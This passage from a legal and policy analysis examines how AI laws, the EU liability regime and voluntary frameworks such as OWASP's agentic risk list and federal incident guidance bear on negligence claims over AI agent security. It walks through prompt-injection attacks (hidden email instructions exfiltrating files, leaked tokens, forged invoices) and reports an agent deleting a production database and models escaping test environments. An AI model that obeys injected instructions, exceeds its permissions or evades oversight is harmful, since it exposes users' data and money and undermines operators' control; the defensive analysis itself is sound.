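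Existing clauses also apply to some AI agents without mentioning them. If an engineer at a defence contractor lets an agent read controlled drawings, the computers that handle those drawings must meet the 110 requirements of Revision 2, and the contractor's yearly affirmation covers them. But NIST wrote Revision 2 before companies used such agents, and none of its requirements deals specifically with prompt injection. A contractor could therefore truthfully report a perfect score while running an agent that an attacker could redirect with an email. A rule that the government proposed again in June 2026 would extend similar duties to nearly all federal contractors, who would attest to their own compliance with Revision 3.

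## AI laws that refer to voluntary frameworks: Colorado, Texas, California and the European Union

Colorado, Texas, California and the European Union have all given voluntary frameworks some role in their AI laws, but few of these laws deal with the security of AI agents. Colorado's was about discrimination, Texas's is about deliberate misuse, and California's best-known AI law is about catastrophes. A California law on AI audits, signed in September 2026, comes closer to dealing with agent security, as do the EU's rules on AI security and defective products.

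### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, required developers of "high-risk" AI systems, and businesses that deployed them, to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. High-risk systems were those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. The Act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, age or disability.

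The Act used the language of negligence but applied it only to discrimination. A company that used an agent to screen job applications would have had to take care that the agent did not disadvantage older applicants. The Act would not have required the company to guard against an applicant who hid instructions in a CV to make the agent email out other people's files.

The Act named two voluntary frameworks. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, such as a written policy, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. Outside auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, but NIST offers no certification for its framework.

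Under Colorado's AI Act, a firm earned a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care by meeting the Act's requirements and any rules the attorney general added. For most deployers, the requirements included a risk management programme, yearly impact assessments and notices to consumers. The programme had to be reasonable in light of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable recognised framework, but following one of these did not by itself create the presumption. Whether the programme was reasonable also depended on the deployer's size, the nature of its systems and the sensitivity of its data. Ohio's safe harbour for data security uses similar factors.

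The frameworks had a more direct role in a separate affirmative defence. A firm could use it if it found and cured a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and was "otherwise in compliance with" a framework the Act accepted. The first option was NIST's AI framework "and" ISO/IEC 42001, so a firm choosing it apparently had to follow both. The other options were a different recognised framework at least as strict as the Act, or one chosen by the attorney general. Compliance with NIST's AI framework would have been hard to prove because, like NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, it has no fixed requirements.

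Neither the presumption nor the defence would have helped in a private lawsuit, because only the attorney general could enforce the Act and both applied only when the attorney general sued. Either side in a negligence case could still have offered the NIST framework as evidence of what reasonable care required, but under the ordinary rules on custom, not because of the Act.

### How Colorado removed the duty

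Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), they could not agree on changes in 2025 and only postponed it. In a special session that August, they passed a bill that moved the start date to 30 June 2026. Werner's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024) identifies the bill in a later update as SB25B-004.

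Elon Musk's AI company xAI then sued to block the Act, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*, a federal magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and the state's attorney general on 27 April 2026. xAI agreed not to seek an injunction until the state had adopted rules under the Act or a replacement. In return, the attorney general agreed not to enforce the Act, or investigate violations of it, until 14 days after the court ruled on that request.

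Legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The Senate's final vote was 34 to 1.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals the whole 2024 text, including its duty of reasonable care, and replaces it with a disclosure law. The new law contains no presumption that a firm took reasonable care and no reference to NIST or ISO/IEC 42001. Businesses must tell people when they use automated technology to influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the business must explain the technology's role within 30 days and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable.

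Colorado's duty of care appears to have been law since 30 June 2026, the start date of the 2024 Act, because most of the new law, including its repeal of that Act, does not take effect until 1 January 2027. This makes the common report that Colorado removed the duty before it ever applied less certain. Morrison Foerster (2026), for example, wrote that the 2024 Act "will not take effect". The duty has had no practical force, because the attorney general, who alone could enforce it, had agreed not to.

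The new law may also be slow to take effect. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that the agreement with xAI also covers any replacement law, so enforcement may have to wait for the court's ruling. The state published draft rules in October 2026 and promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a promise does not bind the attorney general, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

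Senate Bill 26-189 covers agents only if their output influences a decision about someone's education, job, home, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits, and it does not require anyone to secure them. It could still produce useful evidence for a negligence claim, because developers must tell business customers about a system's known limitations and risks and how to monitor it. If a developer warned that its screening tool might obey instructions hidden in uploaded documents, a customer that ignored the warning could hardly claim not to have known of the danger. Compliance with the law is no defence under any other law, and the law preserves existing remedies, including product liability.

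### The Texas defence

Texas took a narrower approach from the start. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, mainly bans developing or deploying AI for certain harmful purposes, including encouraging self-harm or crime, unlawfully discriminating against a protected group, and producing child sexual abuse material. The bans apply only to intentional conduct, and a discriminatory effect alone does not prove intent to discriminate. The attorney general enforces the law, must give a company 60 days to cure a violation, and can seek up to $200,000 for a violation that cannot be cured.

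Under the Texas law, a defendant can escape liability if it discovers its own violation through certain methods, including user feedback, testing (such as adversarial testing) and internal review. Internal review counts only if the firm "substantially complies" with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised AI risk framework. The Profile, a 2024 companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, applies that framework to systems that produce text, images and code. A firm that finds the problem through testing or user feedback does not need to comply with any framework. The Texas defence therefore supports the NIST framework less than it first appears to. It is also weaker support than Ohio's data security safe harbour, which protects a firm from private tort claims.

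The Texas law hardly applies to agent security, because a company whose agent follows injected instructions did not intend the result. But the Generative AI Profile, which the law names, describes prompt injection, including the indirect kind, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the system is likely to retrieve. A company that adopts the Profile to prepare for a discrimination case will have a document in its files that warns of this danger, and a negligence plaintiff could use it to prove that the company knew of the risk.

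### California's published safety frameworks

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft, and responds to serious incidents. The framework must also describe the company's approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", according to the legislative summary reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

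The law lets developers choose which standards to use, but they must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework explaining their approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). A developer that says it follows a NIST document can thus make that document enforceable against it by the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Unlike the SEC in the SolarWinds case, California's attorney general does not have to show that the developer misled investors, because the duty to comply is in the statute.

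This approach is weak because the developer chooses what to promise. A cautious lawyer might advise a developer to describe its standards in general terms, since only SolarWinds' more specific statements left it open to a fraud claim. But SB 53 does require the developer to address each listed subject, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 covers agents that could cause extreme harm. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it. But the incident must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An agent that leaks one company's customer records falls far below this threshold, and the business that deployed the agent is usually not a frontier developer.

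### California's audit law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Of these state laws, only SB 813 directly sets out how courts should treat compliance with an AI standard in lawsuits over harm.

The first version would have gone much further. In April 2025 the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described a bill that gave civil immunity for harm caused by an AI system if a private body approved by the state's attorney general had certified the system. Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". Such a law would have left victims without a claim even if the AI certificate had proved as mistaken as the one CardSystems held.

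By July 2026 legislators had removed the immunity from the bill. The Assembly committee's analysis describes a version in which a new state commission would write two kinds of standard, one for meeting minimum legal requirements and a more demanding one for systems that went well beyond them. Legislators then dropped the commission too. The final law requires an existing body, the Government Operations Agency, to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Hiring one of these auditors is optional. The agency must consider existing standards and frameworks when it sets the criteria.

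The final text also provides that, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This is close to the general rule on custom and to New Mexico's jury instruction on industry codes, but it settles in advance a common dispute over whether the jury may hear about the audit. If a plaintiff objects, a defendant in California can now answer that the legislature has declared it relevant. The plaintiff can presumably use the same clause if the audit found faults. Another provision states that the law does not create liability solely for failing to meet a standard, so a plaintiff cannot treat a missed item as negligence per se.

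SB 813 can apply to agent security because neither its definition of AI nor its clause on lawsuits is limited to a type of harm. Whether it will depends on which standards the agency identifies. The agency has to "identify and consider" existing standards only for use in developing its criteria for auditors, so a court might have to decide whether identifying a standard for that purpose brings it within the clause.

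A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered ones from doing audits that companies need to comply with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state to recognise independent AI verification, after Connecticut and Virginia, although Newsom's office called the laws the first of their kind.

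### Federal efforts to override state laws

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI in ways it considers burdensome. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025 the president issued an executive order telling the attorney general to challenge state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade courts or Congress to override one. In September 2026 Newsom and OpenAI were still calling for national legislation.

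The campaign has had its clearest effect in Colorado. In the xAI case, the Justice Department argued that making companies reduce algorithmic discrimination violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and the state agreed to suspend enforcement before any judge had ruled on the argument. It is harder to judge how far the lawsuit caused the repeal, because Polis had wanted changes since 2024 and a working group that included the governor's and attorney general's offices had been negotiating a replacement.

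The FTC added to the pressure in July 2026 by proposing a policy statement (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). The December order had asked the agency to explain when state laws that force changes to truthful AI outputs conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the proposal singled out Colorado's rule against algorithmic discrimination, although the state had already passed the law repealing it. An agency's policy statement does not bind the courts, but it can discourage other states from passing similar laws.

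These arguments would be hard to apply to agent security. A rule that companies must protect their agents from prompt injection does not require anyone to treat people differently by race or sex, or require a model to alter a truthful answer. The executive order also does not change ordinary negligence law. If states become reluctant to pass AI statutes, courts will have fewer statutes to consult and will probably rely more on custom and voluntary frameworks to decide what reasonable care requires.

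### Harmonised standards under the EU's AI Act

The European Union has a more formal way of giving technical standards legal effect. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, and the European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write detailed standards for meeting them. Experts draft each standard, national standards bodies comment and vote on it, and the Commission decides whether to publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A standard is legally a harmonised standard only after that reference is published.

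If a provider follows a harmonised standard, its system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The standard is voluntary, but a provider that uses other methods must show that they satisfy the Act, which is usually slower and riskier. A regulator can still challenge a provider that followed the standard, but must show what is wrong. The presumption addresses the kind of complaint that Wyndham made about fair notice.

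Article 15 contains the requirement that matters most for agents. High-risk systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The article lists several attacks, including corrupting training data and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". An email that makes an agent ignore its user's wishes fits that last description, although the article does not mention prompt injection by name. Article 15 goes further than either Colorado law because it makes security itself a legal requirement.

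But Article 15 covers only high-risk systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery and medical devices. Article 15 would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants, but not one that books travel or writes software.

The Commission originally wanted the standards for the AI Act by April 2025, but the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was still a draft at the beginning of 2026. The standards were delayed partly because the standards bodies could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, which helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives. The AI Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and rights, so European experts began a separate standard for quality management.

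The delay in the standards postponed the EU's high-risk requirements, which were due to apply from August 2026. Companies complained that they could not prepare without the standards, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus. The EU then moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. American negligence law, by contrast, applies even when no framework exists.

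Until harmonised standards exist, developers of general-purpose models, such as those that most agents run on, can rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the Act. The code was published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models and covers protecting them from theft and large-scale dangers such as loss of control. The chapter does not cover how an ordinary business secures an agent it has bought.

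### From a British code to a European standard

In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. Its 13 principles run from designing a system securely to disposing of its data and models. The code lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. Under the code, if an AI system will interact with other systems, its developers and operators should give it only the permissions it needs and assess the risk of granting them. For example, an agent that drafts replies to customers should not also be able to issue refunds unless its job requires it.

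The government intended the code to become an international standard and took it to ETSI, a standards organisation based in France with members from many countries, including Britain. ETSI published a version as a technical specification in April 2025 and then, after a vote by national standards bodies, as a full European Standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026.

EN 304 223 is a European Standard but not a harmonised one, because it was not written to answer the Commission's request under the AI Act. Following it therefore gives no presumption of conformity. For now, like other voluntary frameworks, it has legal value only as possible evidence of reasonable care or as a contract term.

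Britain has already made law from one code of this kind. In 2018 the government published 13 voluntary guidelines for securing internet-connected consumer devices such as cameras and smart speakers. ETSI turned them into a technical specification in 2019 and a European Standard in 2020. Since April 2024, British law has required manufacturers to follow rules based on the first three: no universal default passwords, a public way to report security flaws, and a clear statement of how long the device will receive updates. The legislators chose measures that inspectors can easily check. If they treat the AI code the same way, a specific rule about an agent's permissions is more likely to become law than a broad principle such as designing for security.

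### Liability for defective software in Europe

The AI Act does not give an injured person a right to compensation. That right comes partly from the revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Liability under the directive is strict, so the claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

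The 1985 directive left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one defines software as a product, whether it comes on a device or over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's ability to learn after its release, its foreseeable interaction with other products, and "relevant product safety requirements, including safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". A manufacturer remains liable for a defect caused by a missing security update if providing updates was within its control. It cannot reduce its liability to the claimant by showing that a criminal exploited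 the weakness, so an argument like Target's about the thieves would not defeat a claim.

Several rebuttable presumptions help claimants who cannot see inside a complicated product. A court will presume a defect in any of three situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce;
- the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred;
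- the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

If the claimant has proved a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court will presume that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. These rules address the difficulty of proving causation that Och expects American plaintiffs to face.

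The second presumption depends on mandatory requirements, so a breach of a voluntary framework will not trigger it. Many agents face few mandatory security requirements so far. Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law that sets security requirements for software and connected devices, also begin in December 2027. Until then, a claimant injured by an ordinary agent will usually have to argue that the agent did not provide the safety people could expect. EN 304 223 could be useful evidence.

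The directive also limits the kinds of damage it covers. Individuals can claim for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but not for property or data used only for professional purposes. If a prompt injection made a household agent delete a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of recovering them. If the same attack made the agent send the family's savings to a fraudster, they could claim nothing under the directive, because it does not cover purely financial loss. A company that lost its business records could not claim either. The economic loss doctrine leaves a similar gap in American negligence law, and many of the most likely agent failures fall into that gap.

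A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of the gap. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault, covering whatever kinds of loss each country's law already compensated. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, for example by ignoring a requirement of the AI Act, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. This would have made the AI Act, and indirectly its harmonised standards, relevant to ordinary compensation claims. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it completed the withdrawal later that year. A European business that loses money through a hijacked agent must therefore rely on its contract with the supplier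 or prove fault and causation under national law.

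## The OWASP agent list and the US agencies' agent guidance

Since most AI laws do not deal with the security of ordinary agents, courts will have to look elsewhere to decide what a careful firm does. Several bodies published guidance they could use between December 2025 and October 2026. OWASP, the non-profit behind the web list that the FTC cited against CafePress, published a list of ten risks for agents. Singapore's government issued a framework for organisations that deploy them. NIST started a programme on agent standards, and in October it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in publishing ten practices for handling incidents.

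All of this guidance is voluntary. A plaintiff in an ordinary negligence case would probably find the OWASP list most useful, because it deals directly with prompt injection and recommends measures that a business running an agent can take.

### The ten risks

OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, after more than a year of work with over 100 security researchers, technology suppliers and users. The ten risks are:

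1. Agent goal hijack: an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads and so changes what it is working towards.
2. Tool misuse and exploitation: the agent uses a tool it is allowed to use in a harmful way, such as deleting valid records when told to clear out old ones.
3. Identity and privilege abuse: the agent obtains or inherits permissions that its task does not require.
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: a plug-in, tool or other outside component contains malicious code or hidden instructions.
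5. Unexpected code execution: the agent writes or runs harmful code in the course of a task.
6. Memory and context poisoning: an attacker puts false information into the agent's stored memory, where it affects later tasks.
7. Insecure inter-agent communication: an attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents.
8. Cascading failures: one agent's error spreads through other agents that rely on its output.
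9. Human-agent trust exploitation: a person approves a harmful action because the agent has presented it convincingly.
10. Rogue agents: an agent departs from its intended purpose and acts harmfully, sometimes while appearing to work normally.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, from a project led by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, says the ten dangers it lists "are not theoretical risks", but it names a real incident for only six. For rogue agents, it cites a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database. Sotiropoulos's slides, *Agentic Security* (2026), give scenarios for the other four: identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures and misplaced human trust. A plaintiff harmed in one of the six ways can argue that the industry had already seen the danger occur. For the other four, the list is better evidence that experts predicted the danger than that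 it had occurred.

OWASP also recommends the principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. This goes further than limiting permissions, because it also covers whether the agent should act without a person's approval. In Hand's terms, the burden of this precaution is the labour that the company hoped to save by using an agent.

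### Checking the measures against two of the risks

Goal hijacking often starts with prompt injection. Sotiropoulos describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The attacker sends the company an email with a hidden instruction. Later, an employee asks the assistant to summarise the email thread. The hidden text tells the assistant to reply with the full conversation and earlier attachments, so it sends confidential files to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything suspicious.

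LatticeFlow, a company that offers tests for AI systems, has rewritten OWASP's recommendations as 41 controls. Its *OWASP / Agentic Top 10* also attaches tests to some of these controls. The tests are designed for Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, and give some idea of what an outsider could check after an incident.

The main control against goal hijacking is to treat everything the agent reads as untrusted and to screen it before it can affect the agent's plans. LatticeFlow tests this in three ways. The first test checks whether the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the agent, contains such a rule. An outsider can check this easily, but finding the rule does not prove that the agent obeys it. The second test checks whether there is a screen on what tools return to the agent, such as the text of an email. According to LatticeFlow, this test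 always fails because the service does not support adding one. The third test is a simulated attack, in which an automated adversary tries over several rounds to draw the agent away from its intended use. An agent that passes may still give way to other attacks.

The test that always fails could lead the parties to dispute the burden of precautions. A business that rents the service could argue that the measure was not available to it. The plaintiff would answer that the business could have chosen another service or kept the agent away from confidential email, and the court would have to weigh the burden of those alternatives.

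OWASP's list also recommends defining the agent's goals and permitted actions in the system prompt and requiring human approval for any change. An auditor can verify this from the prompt and the record of changes to it. Compliance with the advice to require confirmation before high-impact actions is harder to judge. LatticeFlow checks that approval steps exist for every action the operator has designated as high-risk, so the result depends on the operator's choices. The assistant in the email example could pass this check if nobody had designated sending attachments outside the company as high-risk.

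The remaining control is to record the agent's normal behaviour and raise an alert when it changes. LatticeFlow attaches no test to this control. An outsider could confirm that alerts exist, but experts might disagree about how large a change should have triggered one.

Identity and privilege abuse depends on what an agent has permission to do. Agents reach other systems with credentials called tokens, and whoever holds a token can use its permissions. In Sotiropoulos's example, a coding assistant has a powerful token for GitHub, a service that stores software. When the assistant hands a task to a second agent, which should have few permissions, the token leaks to that agent. An attacker then asks the second agent to make a company's private code public, and the token lets it do so.

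The recommended precaution is to give each agent credentials that last for only one task and permit only what that task requires. Of the measures against these two risks, this one is closest to the PCI DSS ban on keeping magnetic-stripe data. A token normally has an expiry time and a set of permissions that an investigator can read, though whether the permissions were narrow enough is still open to argument. An outsider can also test whether the operator clears an agent's memory and files between sessions, for example by planting information in one session and looking for it in the next.

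LatticeFlow has no tests for the other two controls on permissions. One is to recheck an agent's permissions at a central point before each sensitive step, and the other is to raise an alert when an agent gains permissions through another agent. An engineer could probably verify both by examining the system, but would need the operator's cooperation or a court order.

LatticeFlow attaches at least one test to 19 of the list's 41 controls. One test, for human approval, is attached to five of those 19, and none of the four controls on communication between agents has a test. These figures describe one company's tests for one service, so an auditor may still be able to check the controls that have no test. But they suggest that an auditor could not simply mark the whole list as passed or failed.

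Prompt injection is also harder to prevent than SQL injection. OWASP's agent list is good evidence that the danger is well known, but none of the measures it recommends is as reliable as the cheap fix for SQL injection. A plaintiff may do better to argue that the company should have limited the damage, for example by giving the agent narrower credentials, than that it should have prevented the attack.

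### Who wrote the list and who uses it

The list has more authority as evidence if it records the view of a large part of the industry. The New Jersey Supreme Court admitted the safety manuals in *McComish* for that reason. OWASP has a good case that its list meets this test because, according to Sotiropoulos, the public consultation included NIST, Britain's financial regulator, JPMorgan, Airbus and the insurance broker Marsh.

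The people behind the OWASP list are not entirely neutral, however. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name eleven members of the expert board that reviewed it. Six are from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Oracle and the agent security company Zenity, while one is from NIST and two are from Britain's Alan Turing Institute. A defendant might argue that these companies recommend measures they sell. That argument is weaker against a measure such as short-lived credentials, which many firms can adopt with tools they already have.

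The NIST member, Apostol Vassilev, said in OWASP's announcement that the list "sets a new standard for how we approach Agentic AI security". A plaintiff would want to quote this, but a board member's praise does not mean that NIST has adopted the list. Agreement between frameworks may be less independent than it looks, because Sotiropoulos, who co-led the OWASP list, also wrote the implementation guide to the British AI security code that ETSI turned into a European Standard.

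The evidence of adoption is thinner than OWASP's launch material suggests. Sotiropoulos and colleagues wrote that Microsoft, NVIDIA and Amazon Web Services referred to OWASP's work on agents, but they were using earlier OWASP documents on threats and threat modelling. At least one framework for the finance industry has since included the list itself, as FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* shows. Such references show that specialists know the list, but to prove a custom under the third Restatement, a plaintiff would need evidence that ordinary firms carry out its measures, perhaps from surveys, audits or the testimony of people who run agents at similar companies.

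In early December 2026 the current edition of OWASP's agent list was still the one from December 2025, although OWASP had added two more parts of a guide to data security for generative AI that November. A stable text is convenient in litigation because the parties do not have to argue about which version was in force on the day of an attack. When it launched the list, OWASP also announced an "Agentic Adoption Challenge", which would recognise and certify organisations that put the list into practice. A certificate would give a defendant better evidence of care than its own account of its security. OWASP also planned to map the list to other standards, including AIUC-1.

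### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced its programme on agents on 17 February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three strands of work. First, NIST would help industry develop standards for agents and promote American leadership in international standards bodies. Second, it would support open-source protocols, the shared technical rules that agents use to connect to tools and to one another. Third, it would research agent security and identity.

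NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) promises meetings and "voluntary guidelines" to inform industry-led standards, but it does not give NIST power to regulate agents. Its research strand includes security evaluations that buyers could use to compare products. If those evaluations appear, they may matter more in court than the guidelines, because an expert could use them to compare a defendant's agent with others on the market.

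The most detailed document from the start of the programme is a draft concept paper by NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. The paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project on how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. A company has to know which agent is acting (identification), confirm that it is not an impostor (authentication) and decide what it may do (authorisation). The standards under consideration include OAuth, which lets a user give software limited access to an account without handing over a password.

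They also propose linking each agent's actions to the person who authorised them and tracking the data that influenced those actions. These records could help a plaintiff prove causation. If they show that an agent read a malicious email and then used an employee's permissions to send a file, an expert can explain which precaution would have prevented the file from being sent.

For now the paper is weak evidence of what a careful firm must do, because much of it consists of questions. Booth and colleagues ask how to limit an agent's permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, and which controls help to prevent prompt injection. A defendant could cite these questions to argue that the answers were still unsettled in February 2026, while a plaintiff could cite them to show that the danger was well known by then. The proposed project covers only agents within companies,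 not those from untrusted outside sources. It would end in a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products, but Booth and colleagues made its start depend on public feedback.

NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2 November 2026) announced Internal Report 8621, which records the views of more than 400 participants in a May workshop. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term NIST's documents now use for AI.) The report covers attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST listed several tasks as future work, including updating SP 800-61, its general guide to responding to computer security incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. The report does not settle how those responsibilities are divided, which is important in negligence because a plaintiff must show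 what the particular defendant should have done.

### The October 2026 practices

The three federal agencies published their guidance on 16 October 2026, after a summer in which models from several companies had escaped from test environments. By then CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices in five stages:

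| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; organisational and staff readiness |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | Collecting and analysing evidence; stopping undesired activity |
| Recover | Strengthening containment before agents resume work |
| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying government; sharing information publicly |

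Many of the detailed recommendations carry a code from version 2.0 of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. The advice to set criteria for incident severity, for example, refers to the framework's outcome on categorising incidents. These codes could matter in Ohio, where a company has a defence if its security programme reasonably conforms to the framework. Ohio's Act does not name the October practices, but a plaintiff could cite them to show what the framework's outcomes mean for a company that uses agents. The plaintiff could then argue that a programme that did not cover the company's agents did not reasonably conform. The company would answer that the practices are voluntary and that the framework lets it choose its own targets. Some recommendations, such as creating a channel for outsiders to report incidents, have no code, so the plaintiff's argument would not apply to them.

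The intended audience is a more serious obstacle for most plaintiffs. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They added only that the practices "may also apply to deployers". Hale (2026) presents the document the same way in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, a summary for the industrial security trade. A retailer whose customer service agent leaked data could reasonably object that the agencies wrote the practices for other organisations. Such disputes were common in Hurwitz and Lu's survey.

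The plaintiff could reply by citing a press release issued four days later, in which NSA (2026) wrote that the agencies "strongly encourage" all organisations using such systems to adopt the practices. It also called the guidance particularly important for people defending the networks of military contractors. A press release cannot change the document's stated audience, but it could help to show that a deployer had notice of the advice. The emphasis on military contractors may also indicate that a binding version could appear first in military contracting, since Congress has already told the Defense Department to write an AI security framework for the systems it buys.

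The definitions narrow the document's use further. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the means of human oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The agencies therefore treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed and do not count it as the primary cause of a control incident.

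Suppose a company tells an agent to prepare a supplier's payment but not to send it. If the agent sends the money on its own, this could be a control incident, of which the agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as an example. If it sends the money because a forged invoice contained hidden instructions, the injection itself falls outside the agencies' definition, although the event may still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The loss could be the same in both cases, but in the second, OWASP's list would help a plaintiff more than the agencies' guidance would.

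The NSA's press release defines the term differently, as significant actions with real-world effects "outside of the user's intent". That wording could cover the forged invoice but might exclude an incident confined to a company's test systems. In a dispute over what the guidance covers, the guidance itself should carry more weight than the press release.

The agencies define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Foreseeability is also central to negligence. If a company records a near-miss under this definition and does nothing, the record will be strong evidence that the company could have foreseen a later incident of the same kind. The definition leaves some room for judgement because the agencies have left a severity scoring system to future work.

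The practices also recommend independent external auditors. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small non-profits and research groups for outside testing. The guidance creates no certificate, so companies that follow it will have auditors' reports of differing scope and quality. Johnson also notes that the guidance recommends involving executives more in decisions to pause or restart a project, after they have been told about the risks. A company that does this will have a record of who accepted a risk and what they knew, which either side could use in a later lawsuit.

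### Singapore's framework

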